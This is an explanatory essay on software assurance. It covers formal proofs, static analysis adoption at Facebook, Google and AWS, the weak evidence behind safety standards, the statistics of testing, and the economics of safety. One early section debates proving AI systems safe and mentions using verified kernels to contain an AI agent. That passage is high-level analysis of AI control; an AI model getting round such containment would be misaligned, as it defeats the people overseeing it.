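According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean that people wrote for the project was the one-line statement of the theorem. An automatic comparison then confirmed that this line matched the statement in Lean's main mathematics library. A company specifying its own product usually has no such reference to compare against, and its specification may run to hundreds of pages.

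An AI system can draft the specification too, as Syme's agents did, but somebody still has to check that it describes what people want. An agent working from the faulty draft of the cooling-tank program, which counted the existing water twice, could have written a specification with the same double count, and the proof would have succeeded.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written low-level code are correct. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, fed random inputs to a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in the supporting code that runs Lean programs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in Lean let through a short, bogus proof. Lean's developers have since patched the bug.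 Claude's proof had also passed two independent checkers, so it did not depend on Lean alone.

Engineers can fix faults like these. The difficulty with a large language model is more basic, because nobody knows how to write the statement to be proved. A first attempt might be:

```
For every input x:  harmful(model(x)) = false
```

The model is a long but exact calculation, so model(x) has a precise meaning. "Harmful" is hard to define in the same way because whether an output does harm depends on events outside the program. The same instructions for growing bacteria can help a student pass an exam or help someone plan an attack. A company could replace "harmful" with a list of banned phrases and perhaps prove that the model never produces them, but the model could still give the same dangerous advice in other words.

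### Could anyone prove an AI system safe?

Some researchers think guarantees are possible anyway. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes three components: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system will meet the specification if the world model is right. Such a proof could cover cases that no tester tried but that a capable AI system or a determined attacker might find. People would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a much simpler program could check it.

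Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing tool used by about a million developers, disputes this in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One objection is that AI models are too large. Even a small model has a few billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), which Hatfield-Dodds considers far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact would simplify the task, but the result would apply to a different system from the one people use.

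The recent mathematical proofs weaken this objection a little because they show that agents can manage arguments tens of millions of lines long, but none of them concerns the parameters of a large model.

The objection to the world model is harder to answer. Hatfield-Dodds argues that if a proof is only as good as its model of the world, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed that machines for making DNA should require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

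Defenders reply that critics focus on the most ambitious version of the idea. Supporters have also proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA machine that cannot make certain known pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Engineers could specify these with current knowledge, but that is because they cover much less. A guarantee about known pathogens, for example, would not stop someone from making a new one.

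The two sides disagree less about ordinary software. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified programs, but doubts that such programs can replace general AI systems, because machine learning will remain better at some tasks. Verified programs could still help to contain those systems. Klein and colleagues proved that seL4 stops any program from changing data it has no permission to change. This would hold for an AI agent whatever it was trying to do, though the agent could still do harm with the permissions it had.

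## Tools that do not fit the way engineers work

Static analysis needs no proof and usually no specification, yet engineers often ignore its warnings. Facebook learned by accident that whether engineers act on these warnings depends heavily on when they see them.

### One analyser, deployed twice

In 2013 Facebook bought the start-up behind Infer, a static analyser that looks for faults such as null pointer errors, which can crash an app. At first Infer checked all the code of Facebook's Android app once a night and listed the issues it found. Its team reviewed the list and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false alarms.

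The team then moved Infer into code review, where colleagues read a proposed change before it joins the main code. Infer checked each change and posted its warnings as comments. Developers fixed over 70% of the warnings, though the analysis and false-alarm rate were the same as before.

Facebook's developers were not surprised, and they gave two reasons why warnings about existing code are harder to act on than comments during review. First, a developer who gets a warning about unrelated code has to put the current problem aside and work out how the other code behaves, whereas during review they already have the right code in mind. Second, the person who caused an old fault may have left the company, and whoever inherits the warning may never have worked on that code, whereas a comment on a new change goes to the person who just wrote it.

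Facebook did not randomly assign warnings to the list or to review, so other differences may explain part of the gap in fix rates. In review, Infer normally reported only new faults, while the list included old ones that had survived testing and use and so may have mattered less. Infer's comments were also harder to ignore in review because reviewers could see them. But the gap was too large to be chance. If developers had been willing to fix 70% of the listed issues, the probability of their fixing almost none of 20 to 30 would be practically zero. The new deployment clearly made a large difference, but the comparison can't show how much each cause contributed.

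The move also took serious engineering. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues explain in *Moving Fast with Software Verification* that a full analysis could take over four hours, while a review comment had to arrive within about ten minutes. Even good warnings from a full analysis would have come too late, so Infer saved the results of a nightly run and re-analysed only the functions that a change affected.

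Google's experience shows that putting warnings into code review is not always enough. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to introduce FindBugs, a Java analyser. In 2006 Google put the nightly results on a dashboard, which engineers rarely used. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640. Google then tried showing the warnings in code review and gave up in 2011, partly because false alarms had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

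Google later succeeded with strict limits on false alarms. A check that stops code from compiling must raise no false alarms, and a check shown in review may be wrong up to 10% of the time. Google counts a warning as false if the developer takes no useful action, so a correct warning that nobody understands also counts as false. Sadowski and colleagues say they chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily, though it seems to suit developers.

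### How false alarms destroy trust

Suppose an analyser produces 1,000 warnings and 50 of them are real faults. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent spent 10 to 20 minutes checking each warning. The table assumes 15 minutes per warning and compares this analyser with one that finds the same faults but just meets Google's 10% limit.

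| | 5% of warnings real | 90% of warnings real |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings to check | 1,000 | 56 |
| Real faults among them | 50 | 50 |
| Total checking time | 250 hours | 14 hours |
| Time per real fault | 5 hours | 17 minutes |

Few engineers would work through all 1,000 warnings. If the warnings come in random order, someone who checks the first ten has a 60% chance of finding no real faults. After two and a half hours of this, they could reasonably decide that the tool is useless, and all 50 faults would stay in the code. An engineer who dismisses every warning unread will be right 95% of the time. If the tool's makers later add a much more accurate check, its warnings will appear among the ones that people have learned to skip.

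The 5% figure is realistic for some tools. Du and colleagues cite earlier studies of large projects, such as the Linux kernel, in which over 95% of open-source analysers' null-pointer warnings were false.

A tool's makers can reduce false alarms by limiting its reports to the warnings most likely to be real, but it will then miss some real faults. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are real, and a filter removes 900 of the false alarms and 10 of the real warnings. The tool now finds only 40 faults, but they are among 90 warnings instead of 1,000. Developers would probably fix more faults than before because they would keep reading the warnings.

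AI may ease this trade-off. Du and colleagues tested language models on 433 warnings from Tencent's advertising software, 328 of them false. The best approach combined a model with static analysis and removed 94–98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real warnings. The AI methods cost between $0.0011 and $0.12 per warning. At those rates, filtering the 1,000 warnings would cost at most $120 and leave 19 to 57 false alarms. The test covered only three common types of fault at one company, so results may be worse elsewhere.

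### What developers complain about

In 2013, Johnson, Song and colleagues, in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, reported on interviews with 20 developers. Sixteen were professionals at one large company, and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. All 20 thought static analysis was useful, but most had complaints about the tools:

| Problem | Developers who raised it |
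|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 19 |
| Changing the tool's settings | 17 |
| Fitting the tool into their work | 15 |
| The way the tool presents its output, including false alarms | 14 |
| Using the tool as a team | 9 |

The 19 developers said that many tools did not give them enough information to tell what was wrong, why it mattered and what to do instead. The researchers also watched most of the developers use a tool, and one had to search the web to find its settings. Another said of static analysis tools, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it". Respondents to the formal methods surveys also complained about tools, but the tools these developers discussed need no mathematics.

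Johnson and colleagues interviewed only 20 people, all of whom had used static analysis. In *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) put similar questions to 2,000 developers chosen at random from across Microsoft and received 375 replies, about a quarter of them from people unfamiliar with program analysis. The biggest complaint was that tools came with the wrong checks switched on, such as rules about how to name variables. Bad warning messages came second and false alarms third. Few developers minded being unable to write their own rules, which had mattered more in the earlier interviews.

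The Microsoft survey also asked why people had stopped using these tools. Only 9% of respondents, or about 34 people, had stopped. Of these, 24% said their team no longer required analysis, 18% had moved to a team or company that did not use it, and 21% could not find a tool that suited them. Respondents complained about the warnings, but those who stopped often did so because of their team's practices. The percentages are rough with so few people, but they are a reason not to assume that the most common complaints are the main reasons people stop.

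Later reviews found many of the same complaints. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) covers 89 papers on tools that look for security holes. More than two-thirds of the papers mentioned false alarms, nearly twice as many as mentioned the next most common problem, poor output. These figures count papers rather than developers, and papers are likely to mention a problem that is already well known.

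Security may be an exception to developers' dislike of false alarms. Umann and Porkoláb's *Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?* describes a 2024 survey that screened out careless respondents by listing fake tools among the real ones. Only 204 of the 1,003 developers who passed this check said they had used a security analyser. Users who had changed their tool's settings had turned extra checks on more often than off, which suggests that they would rather see more false alarms than miss a security hole. This makes sense if one missed hole could do far more harm than losing a few hours to checking alarms.

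Facebook handled this difference by sending warnings to different people. Zoncolan, its security analyser, commented on a developer's change only when the warning was very likely to be right. Less certain warnings went to a security engineer on duty, and the rest went on a list for security specialists. In six months, engineers fixed 211 severe problems that Zoncolan had caught in new changes and another 122 from the list. App developers had ignored Infer's list, but working through lists of possible security holes is part of a security specialist's job.

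### How Amazon changed its methods

Amazon Web Services had a harder task, because someone has to write a specification before a model checker can run. According to Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015), AWS engineer Chris Newcombe was unhappy with the quality of several systems but at first did not consider formal methods, having heard that they suited only tiny problems. Newcombe reconsidered after reading that a researcher had used a formal method to find serious bugs in a well-known, prize-winning design. Colleagues were still hard to persuade, because they had almost no time to try new methods unless a problem forced them to.

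The problem that persuaded them came from DynamoDB, a database that AWS launched in January 2012. Tim Rath, who designed the parts that copy data and recover from failures, had already tested them heavily and written informal proofs. He then learned the specification language TLA+ and described the design in it within a couple of weeks. The model checker found a bug that could lose customers' data. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug, which took at least 35 steps to trigger.

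Newcombe and Rath's group presented TLA+ to other engineers under the title "Debugging Designs". They called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". A team working on the storage service S3 asked for help right after the talk. The team had been considering writing its own program to search every state of a new design, and TLA+ made that unnecessary. Engineers at all levels got useful results within two or three weeks.

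These early users may have been unusually keen, since some had taught themselves in their spare time. Many later engineers struggled with TLA+, so AWS developed P. In P, engineers describe a design as a set of components that send each other messages.

Engineers asked most often about TLA+ how they could know that the code matched the checked design, and in 2015 they had no way to know. Brooker and Desai describe PObserve, a tool built in 2023 that partly addresses this by comparing records of a running system's behaviour with the behaviour its P specification allows. It can catch a mismatch in testing or in live use, but only in behaviour that occurs.

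AWS also adopted lighter methods that give up some certainty in return for less work. One generates large numbers of random inputs and checks the results automatically. Another runs a whole distributed system inside a simulator that controls the timing of every message, so engineers can replay rare failures.

These tests need a source of correct answers, called a test oracle, and a specification can provide one. In the cooling-tank example, the faulty formula turns a level of 1 into 10. The tank holds 10, so a test that checks only for overflow would pass. The correct specification gives 9, so comparing the result with it exposes the error. AWS can use one specification to check a design, test the code and monitor the live system, so the effort of writing it brings several benefits.

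Some of those benefits are easier to show a manager than a failure that never happened. AWS engineers rewrote the code for RSA, a common form of encryption, to run up to 94% faster on one of the company's processors, and used a proof tool to show that the new code was still correct. If a company spent $2 million a year on computing for encryption and the full speed-up applied to all of it, the same work would cost about $1 million. The saving would go to the company and show up in the first year's bills.

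Brooker and Desai still report barriers after some fifteen years of this work. Besides the learning curve and the shortage of expertise, many tools remain academic and hard to use. The lighter methods also have trouble spreading, and many experienced engineers who join AWS have never encountered the kind of simulation described above.

### When rigorous methods became routine

Putting the static analysis cases side by side helps to separate the conditions:

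| Deployment | When developers saw warnings | False alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer, nightly list | Outside their current work | Under 20%, by the team's estimate | Almost none fixed |
| Infer, code review | While changing the code | Same rate | Over 70% fixed |
| FindBugs at Google, code review | While changing the code | Enough to lose developers' trust | Dropped in 2011 |
| Google's later checks, code review | While changing the code | Limit of 10% | In daily use |
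| Tencent's analyser, code review | While changing the code | 76% of the warnings studied | Staff review every warning |

Infer's nightly list had a tolerable false-alarm rate but reached developers at a bad time. FindBugs warnings appeared during code review, when the timing was good, but too many were false alarms. Where developers were free to ignore the warnings, they seem to have needed both good timing and a tolerable false-alarm rate. Tencent's developers check every warning because the company requires it, so a rule can keep a poor tool in use, but this takes a lot of staff time.

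Infer and Google's checks also run automatically on every change, whereas an engineer has to decide to write a TLA+ model. This may be why TLA+ use at AWS was still ad hoc in 2023, despite its success with DynamoDB and management's support. Cedar's developers avoided that problem by releasing a new version only if its model, proofs and tests were up to date.

Infer runs automatically, without a specification, so it can't check whether an app does what its designers wanted. Its makers also sometimes chose a less rigorous approach. In 2016 they were working on a tool to prove that code had no data races, which occur when two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one changes it. Before the tool was due, engineers who were about to make part of the Android app run several tasks at once asked for help. The researchers gave up on full proof and built a simpler checker in time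 for the project. Developers made more than 2,500 fixes in response to it in the year to March 2018.

These companies are all large enough to employ people to build and adapt their own tools. A team of ten might cost $3 million a year, which is $300 per engineer at a company with 10,000 engineers but $60,000 per engineer at one with 50. Smaller companies can use Infer for free because Facebook has published its code, but they still need someone to connect it to their review process and turn off the checks that don't suit them. The biggest complaint at Microsoft was that the wrong checks were on by default.

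## Weak evidence that the practices reduce failures

A manager deciding whether to pay for one of these practices would want to know what share of failures it prevents. The comparison of the photo app and the pacemaker used an invented figure of 60% for this share (s). Nobody has measured the real figure well for formal methods or safety standards.

### Do safety standards work?

The gap in evidence is most surprising for safety standards, because regulators already rely on them. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts conformity with DO-178C as one way to show that an aircraft's software meets its rules. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper by Graydon and Holloway, concluded that researchers know little about whether such standards work, or even what "working" would mean. They argue that relying on an untested standard is an experiment on the people who use the system.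 The experiment will not show whether the standard works unless somebody collects the right data.

Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, looked for evidence that standards improve software at a reasonable cost. They found none for any of the more than 250 software standards they came across. They were more worried that most of the standards were too vague for anyone to find out whether they did this.

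Aviation has the best record. When Daniels published *The Efficacy of DO-178B* in 2014, that previous version of the aviation software standard had been in use for 22 years. More than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and nobody had blamed software failure for the loss of one in passenger service. Daniels found this comforting and surprising, but had no public data showing that the standard was the reason.

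Companies that follow a standard carefully may be careful about everything else too, so the standard may not be the reason their software is safe. Several people at a 2014 workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised thought the best teams would build acceptably safe software without any standard. Pilots also keep some faults from causing accidents. When a faulty unit disrupted a Boeing 777's flight, the pilot switched off the autopilot and landed normally.

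Better statistics would be hard to get. Serious accidents are too rare for researchers to compare standards by their accident rates, and companies keep their fault records private, partly because they fear lawsuits. Some assessors are reportedly more lenient than others, so two products certified under the same standard may have received quite different scrutiny. Even perfect data on older aircraft might not apply to a new one with more complex software.

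One way to avoid these problems is to compare software built to different levels of the same standard. Under DO-178C, developers must meet 71 objectives for the most critical software (Level A), 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. If the extra work helps, Level A software should have fewer faults. Daniels cites an analysis of software for a military transport aircraft that found no significant difference between Levels A and B. But those two levels share nearly all their objectives, so a comparison of A with D would be more informative. Daniels proposed having teams verify the same open-source program to different levels and count the defects each level exposed.

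Even that experiment would miss a large part of the problem. DO-178C mainly checks whether software meets its requirements. In most of the aircraft incidents Daniels discusses, the software did meet its requirements, but they were unsafe in a situation nobody had foreseen. The same was broadly true of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which happened after Daniels wrote. The software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, and its requirements had not properly allowed for that fault.

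In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, McDermid (2014) considers it infeasible to show a link between standards and accidents, and would instead test whether following the higher levels of a standard leaves less uncertainty about the software, starting with an expert review. This test is more practical, but it measures confidence rather than safety.

### Why testing cannot settle it

If accident records are too sparse, a company could collect more data by running the software, but collecting enough on the most serious failures would take far too long.

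Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. After t hours without a failure, the highest rate that is still plausible follows in three steps:

```
Chance of no failure in t hours:    e^(−λt)
Set that chance to 5%:              e^(−λt) = 0.05
Solve for the rate:                 λ = ln(20) / t ≈ 3 / t
```

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/t, a clean run of t hours would have had less than a 5% chance, so statisticians call 3/t the 95% upper bound on the rate. The table shows how long a clean run has to be to support different claims.

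| Claim: no more than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Airliners have to meet the target in the last row for catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this target leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which could fail.

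Some software acts only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, so its reliability is measured over trials rather than hours. If each trial independently has the same chance p of failing, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper bound on p of about 3/n, so after 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be up to 0.3%. At that rate, a product used a million times a day could fail 3,000 times a day. The same arithmetic applies to any series of independent pass-or-fail tests with a constant failure rate, including tests of AI models.

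Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), with a slightly different calculation. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter per hour. At that rate, a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies.

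Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who has no prior opinion of a program and watches it run for t hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, that person should give the program an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify very little confidence that the program will run for the next million without one.

These results assume that the failure rate is constant, that the tests resemble real use, and that testers notice every failure. Real projects usually fall short on at least one of these, so the software is generally less reliable than the formula suggests. An attacker, for instance, will look for the rare input that ordinary use would never produce. The calculation also assumes that nobody changes the software. If engineers fix a fault, they may introduce another, so strictly they should start the testing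 again.

Slow systems that can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to about 16 months. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so their testing can't be shortened this way.

Finding and fixing faults during testing does not get round the limit either. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

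The number of faults a method finds is weak evidence that it reduces failures. The seL4 proof uncovered 144 defects that had gone unnoticed in earlier use, but that count doesn't measure how often they would have caused failures. If most of the faults a method finds would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use, the product may fail almost as often as before.

### Combining tests with other evidence

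Regulators do approve aircraft, so they must be relying on something besides testing. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that it is confidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If q is the probability of that, and f is the chance of failure on each flight if there is a fault, then:

```
Chance of n flights without failure = q + (1 − q) × (1 − f)ⁿ
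```

The first term does not shrink as the number of flights grows. If good development work justifies a q of 99%, the chance of no failure is at least 99% over any number of flights. Regulators can guard against the other 1% by relying on experience in stages. Test flights support flying a few aircraft for the first six months, and six months without a failure then supports flying a larger fleet.

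The 99% is hard to justify. If someone starts with no opinion about a development method and then sees it succeed n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the chance of another success as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and it takes 98 to reach 99%. Each success would have to be a product that met its reliability target, which testing can't establish for the strictest targets. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers for their estimates. The theory explains how a standard could justify confidence, but it needs a measure of how well the standard works, which is missing.

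### Comparisons of formal methods

Ordinary faults are easier to compare because they are common enough to count, but few researchers have compared similar work done with and without formal methods.

Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, studied an information system for air traffic controllers in London. A company called Praxis had built it, in nearly 200,000 lines of C, and gave the researchers its fault records. Praxis had designed some parts formally and others informally, so they could compare the two within one project. Finney (1998), in a thesis that reviews the study, gives the number of code changes that resulted from fault reports before delivery, and the number of changes in roughly the two years afterwards:

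| | Formal design | Informal design |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 102,326 | 78,278 |
| Changes per 1,000 lines before delivery | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Changes per 1,000 lines after delivery | 0.58 | 1.61 |

Before delivery, there was almost no difference between the formally and informally designed code. Afterwards, the formally designed code needed 64% fewer changes per line. With 185 changes, that gap is probably too large to be chance, but the two kinds of code differed in other ways. Praxis had used formal design mostly in the critical parts and assigned those to its best developers. The informally designed parts included the user interface, where people notice faults early. Finney concluded that the study provided no quantitative evidence that formal design alone produces better code.

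The comparison could also understate the benefit. Praxis had written a formal specification for the whole system, and the code was unusually simple throughout, including the informally designed parts. If the specification made the code simpler, it helped both the formally and informally designed parts, and comparing them would miss that benefit. The study also provides little evidence about proof, because Praxis did hardly any.

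The other well-known comparison, *Formal methods application* (Sobel and Clarkson, 2002), is an experiment in which teams of undergraduates wrote a program to schedule lifts. Some had studied formal methods and wrote formal specifications, and the others did neither. All six formal teams passed a set of six tests, compared with five of the 11 other teams whose programs compiled. If formal training made no difference, a split that favourable to the formal teams would occur about 4% of the time.

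But the students had chosen their own groups. Berry and Tichy (2003), in *Comments on "Formal Methods Application"*, argue that the volunteers were probably already keener and more able. They had signed up for harder courses, which sometimes met outside normal class hours, and so received more teaching. They also got 36% more questions right than the average final-year student on a test of analytical skill. Sobel and Clarkson had checked that the groups had similar scores on a standard college entrance test, which doesn't measure motivation. The students probably also knew what result their teacher hoped for.

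Berry suspects that reported successes are due more to the kind of people who choose formal methods than to the methods themselves. The same could be true of AWS's early users of TLA+. Berry and Tichy suggest a better study design, in which all participants learn formal methods and are then randomly assigned to use them or not on the task.

An experiment of this kind would be much more convincing with professionals, but Graydon and Holloway note that professionals are hard to recruit and have little time to spare. Researchers therefore tend to use students and small programs, so managers can reasonably doubt that the results apply to a product that takes years to build.

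### Hoare's question

Perhaps the lack of evidence matters little because software works well enough anyway. Tony Hoare, who helped found the field of program proof, considered this possibility in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996). Many researchers in the 1980s had expected that programs could not grow much larger without formal proof, but programs did grow and proof remained rare.

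According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, professionally written code had roughly 1 to 10 errors per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a system of ten million lines would contain 10,000 to 100,000 errors, yet systems of that size worked. Of several thousand deaths attributed to reliance on computers, software errors explained only about ten. Regehr quotes Hoare as saying that the problem of program correctness had proved "far less serious than predicted".

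Hoare's explanation was that software engineers used the same methods as other engineers. They managed design reviews strictly, tested for a wide range of problems, removed errors from products already in use, and built in more protection than a perfect program would need. Hoare thought proof played only a small direct part in large projects, though the theory behind it helped people understand good practice. Cook (2018), in *Software quality*, found that the question still applied more than twenty years later, when systems were far larger and formal methods were still uncommon.

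This argument is good for common failures but much weaker for rare and severe ones. Removing errors from products in use works best when there are many copies. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running would appear about 200 times a year across a million copies, and the maker would soon hear of it. Across 100 copies, it would appear about once in 50 years. If it then destroyed an aircraft or a chemical plant, engineers would first learn of the fault from the disaster.

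A good record can also end suddenly. Littlewood and Strigini mention that Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. A survey in December 1989 would have counted them as a success. Similarly, a single crash of a full airliner could have raised the death toll in Hoare's paper from ten to several hundred.

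### When it is reasonable to decline

The weak evidence should matter more to managers of some products than others. The photo company's manager can decline a $3 million proof without knowing s, because the expected loss from a serious failure is only $25,000.

For the pacemaker company, the expected loss was $10 million, so the same proof is worth buying only if it prevents more than 30% of serious failures. Taken at face value, the air traffic study suggests a 64% reduction. If better developers and other causes accounted for half of that reduction, the figure would be 32%, barely above the threshold. The study also counted code changes, most of which probably involved no threat to life, and it measured the effect of formal design rather than proof. Two sensible managers could make opposite decisions based on this evidence.

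If AI cut the cost to $100,000, the proof would only have to prevent 1% of serious failures to pay for itself. Not knowing exactly how well proof works would then be a much weaker reason to decline it.

Weak evidence is a better excuse for not adopting a practice when managers can't test the practice themselves. If a product crashes ten times a month, a company can try a new practice on part of it and see within half a year whether crashes there have halved. Nobody can run that trial for a failure expected once in 20 years. But the manager's existing methods are also unproven against such rare failures, because a clean test record is a poor reason to believe that the product is safe from them.

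Weak evidence also makes it risky for a company to drop a practice it already uses. Daniels reports that people who want to cut costs call some of the aviation standard's requirements unnecessary. They may be right, but nobody knows which requirements keep aircraft safe, and a company that dropped a necessary one might not find out until an accident.

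## Who pays when software fails

Even a company that knew exactly how many failures a practice would prevent might not pay for it if customers or strangers would suffer most of the harm. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does.

### Why safety may not pay

Anderson's first example is cash-machine fraud. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. The banks differed in other ways too, so this isn't a clean test, but lack of money can't explain why the banks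 that spent more had more fraud.

Sometimes the loss falls on strangers. In early 2000, attackers took over many ordinary computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's point that people might happily pay $100 to protect their own computers but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon.

Software licences move more of the loss onto customers. Under many of them, the customer accepts the program "as is" and can recover no more than the price paid. Suppose a fault in a $200 accounting program costs a small business $50,000. The business can recover at most $200 and bears the rest. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these terms, especially when somebody has been hurt, and a licence doesn't bind bystanders who never agreed to it. But for ordinary financial losses, these terms can leave the maker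 paying almost nothing.

Customers might pay more for safer software if they could recognise it. Anderson explains why they can't with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers can see a program's features but not how carefully its maker checked it, so a company that spends an extra $20 per copy on checking will struggle to charge $20 more.

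An independent evaluation could help buyers, depending on who pays for it. Under an older American scheme, the government evaluated the products it relied on. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator, so it has a reason to pick whoever asks the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and did not find the scheme satisfactory in any of them, though disputed cases are the ones most likely to have gone wrong. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects for the same reason to AI developers choosing their own safety auditors.

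Careful checking also delays release, and the first product to market may gain the most. A program with many users attracts more users and more companion products, and customers then find it expensive to switch. Anderson calls the attitude of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets. The first product doesn't always win (Google was not the first search engine), but managers who believe it might still have a reason to ship early.

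### Two companies and three months of safety work

Suppose companies A and B are about to launch rival products, and each could spend three months on safety work first. The market will bring in $100 million of profit. If they launch together, they split it equally, but if one launches three months earlier, it gets $70 million and the other gets $30 million. The safety work costs each company $2 million and prevents failures that would cost it $6 million. The table shows what each would earn, in millions of dollars:

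| | B does the safety work | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| A does the safety work | A: 48, B: 48 | A: 28, B: 64 |
| A launches now | A: 64, B: 28 | A: 44, B: 44 |

If B does the safety work, A earns $48 million by doing it too, or $64 million by launching now. If B launches now, A earns $28 million by doing the work, or $44 million by launching now. Either way, A makes $16 million more by launching now, and so does B. Both therefore launch now and earn $44 million each, although each would have earned $48 million if both had done the work. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither company would do the safety work even if managers at both sincerely favoured it.

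Liability changes the outcome only if it is large enough. Suppose a company that skips the safety work must pay another $10 million in damages on average. Launching now still pays $6 million more, so both companies launch now and earn $34 million. The victims get compensation, but the products are no safer. Once the extra damages exceed $16 million, both companies do the work.

The two companies could also agree to wait, but each would gain $16 million by breaking the agreement. They would need a way to check on each other and a penalty larger than that gain. If they expect to compete over many launches, the penalty could be the end of their cooperation. Each later launch without cooperation would cost the company that cheated $4 million, so after five launches it would have lost $20 million, more than it gained by cheating once. Competition law may forbid the agreement because the rivals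 would be jointly delaying their products.

A rule that makes both companies do the work would leave each $4 million better off than if both launched now, so both have a reason to support it if they trust the regulator to enforce it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds competitors in this way. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A company that volunteered such warnings alone might look less secure than rivals that stayed silent.

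The dilemma disappears if a head start is worth little. If launching first moved only $3 million of profit from one company to the other, each would earn more by doing the safety work, whatever its rival did. The dilemma also disappears if the work causes no delay, as when Infer comments on a change that developers are already reviewing. And if the work cost $8 million instead of $2 million, both companies would prefer that neither did it, so they would have no dilemma, though their customers might still suffer.

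### Why formal verification spread in chip design

Chip makers have used formal verification much more widely than software companies, and people often connect this with an expensive fault in Intel's Pentium processor. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, found that the Pentium got some divisions slightly wrong. The table it used for division was missing some entries. Intel blamed a script that had left out five entries, but Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the circuit and found that a mathematical mistake had left out 16, five of which cause the errors. Ordinary testing can easily miss such a fault because nobody writes a test for an entry they believe the chip will never use.

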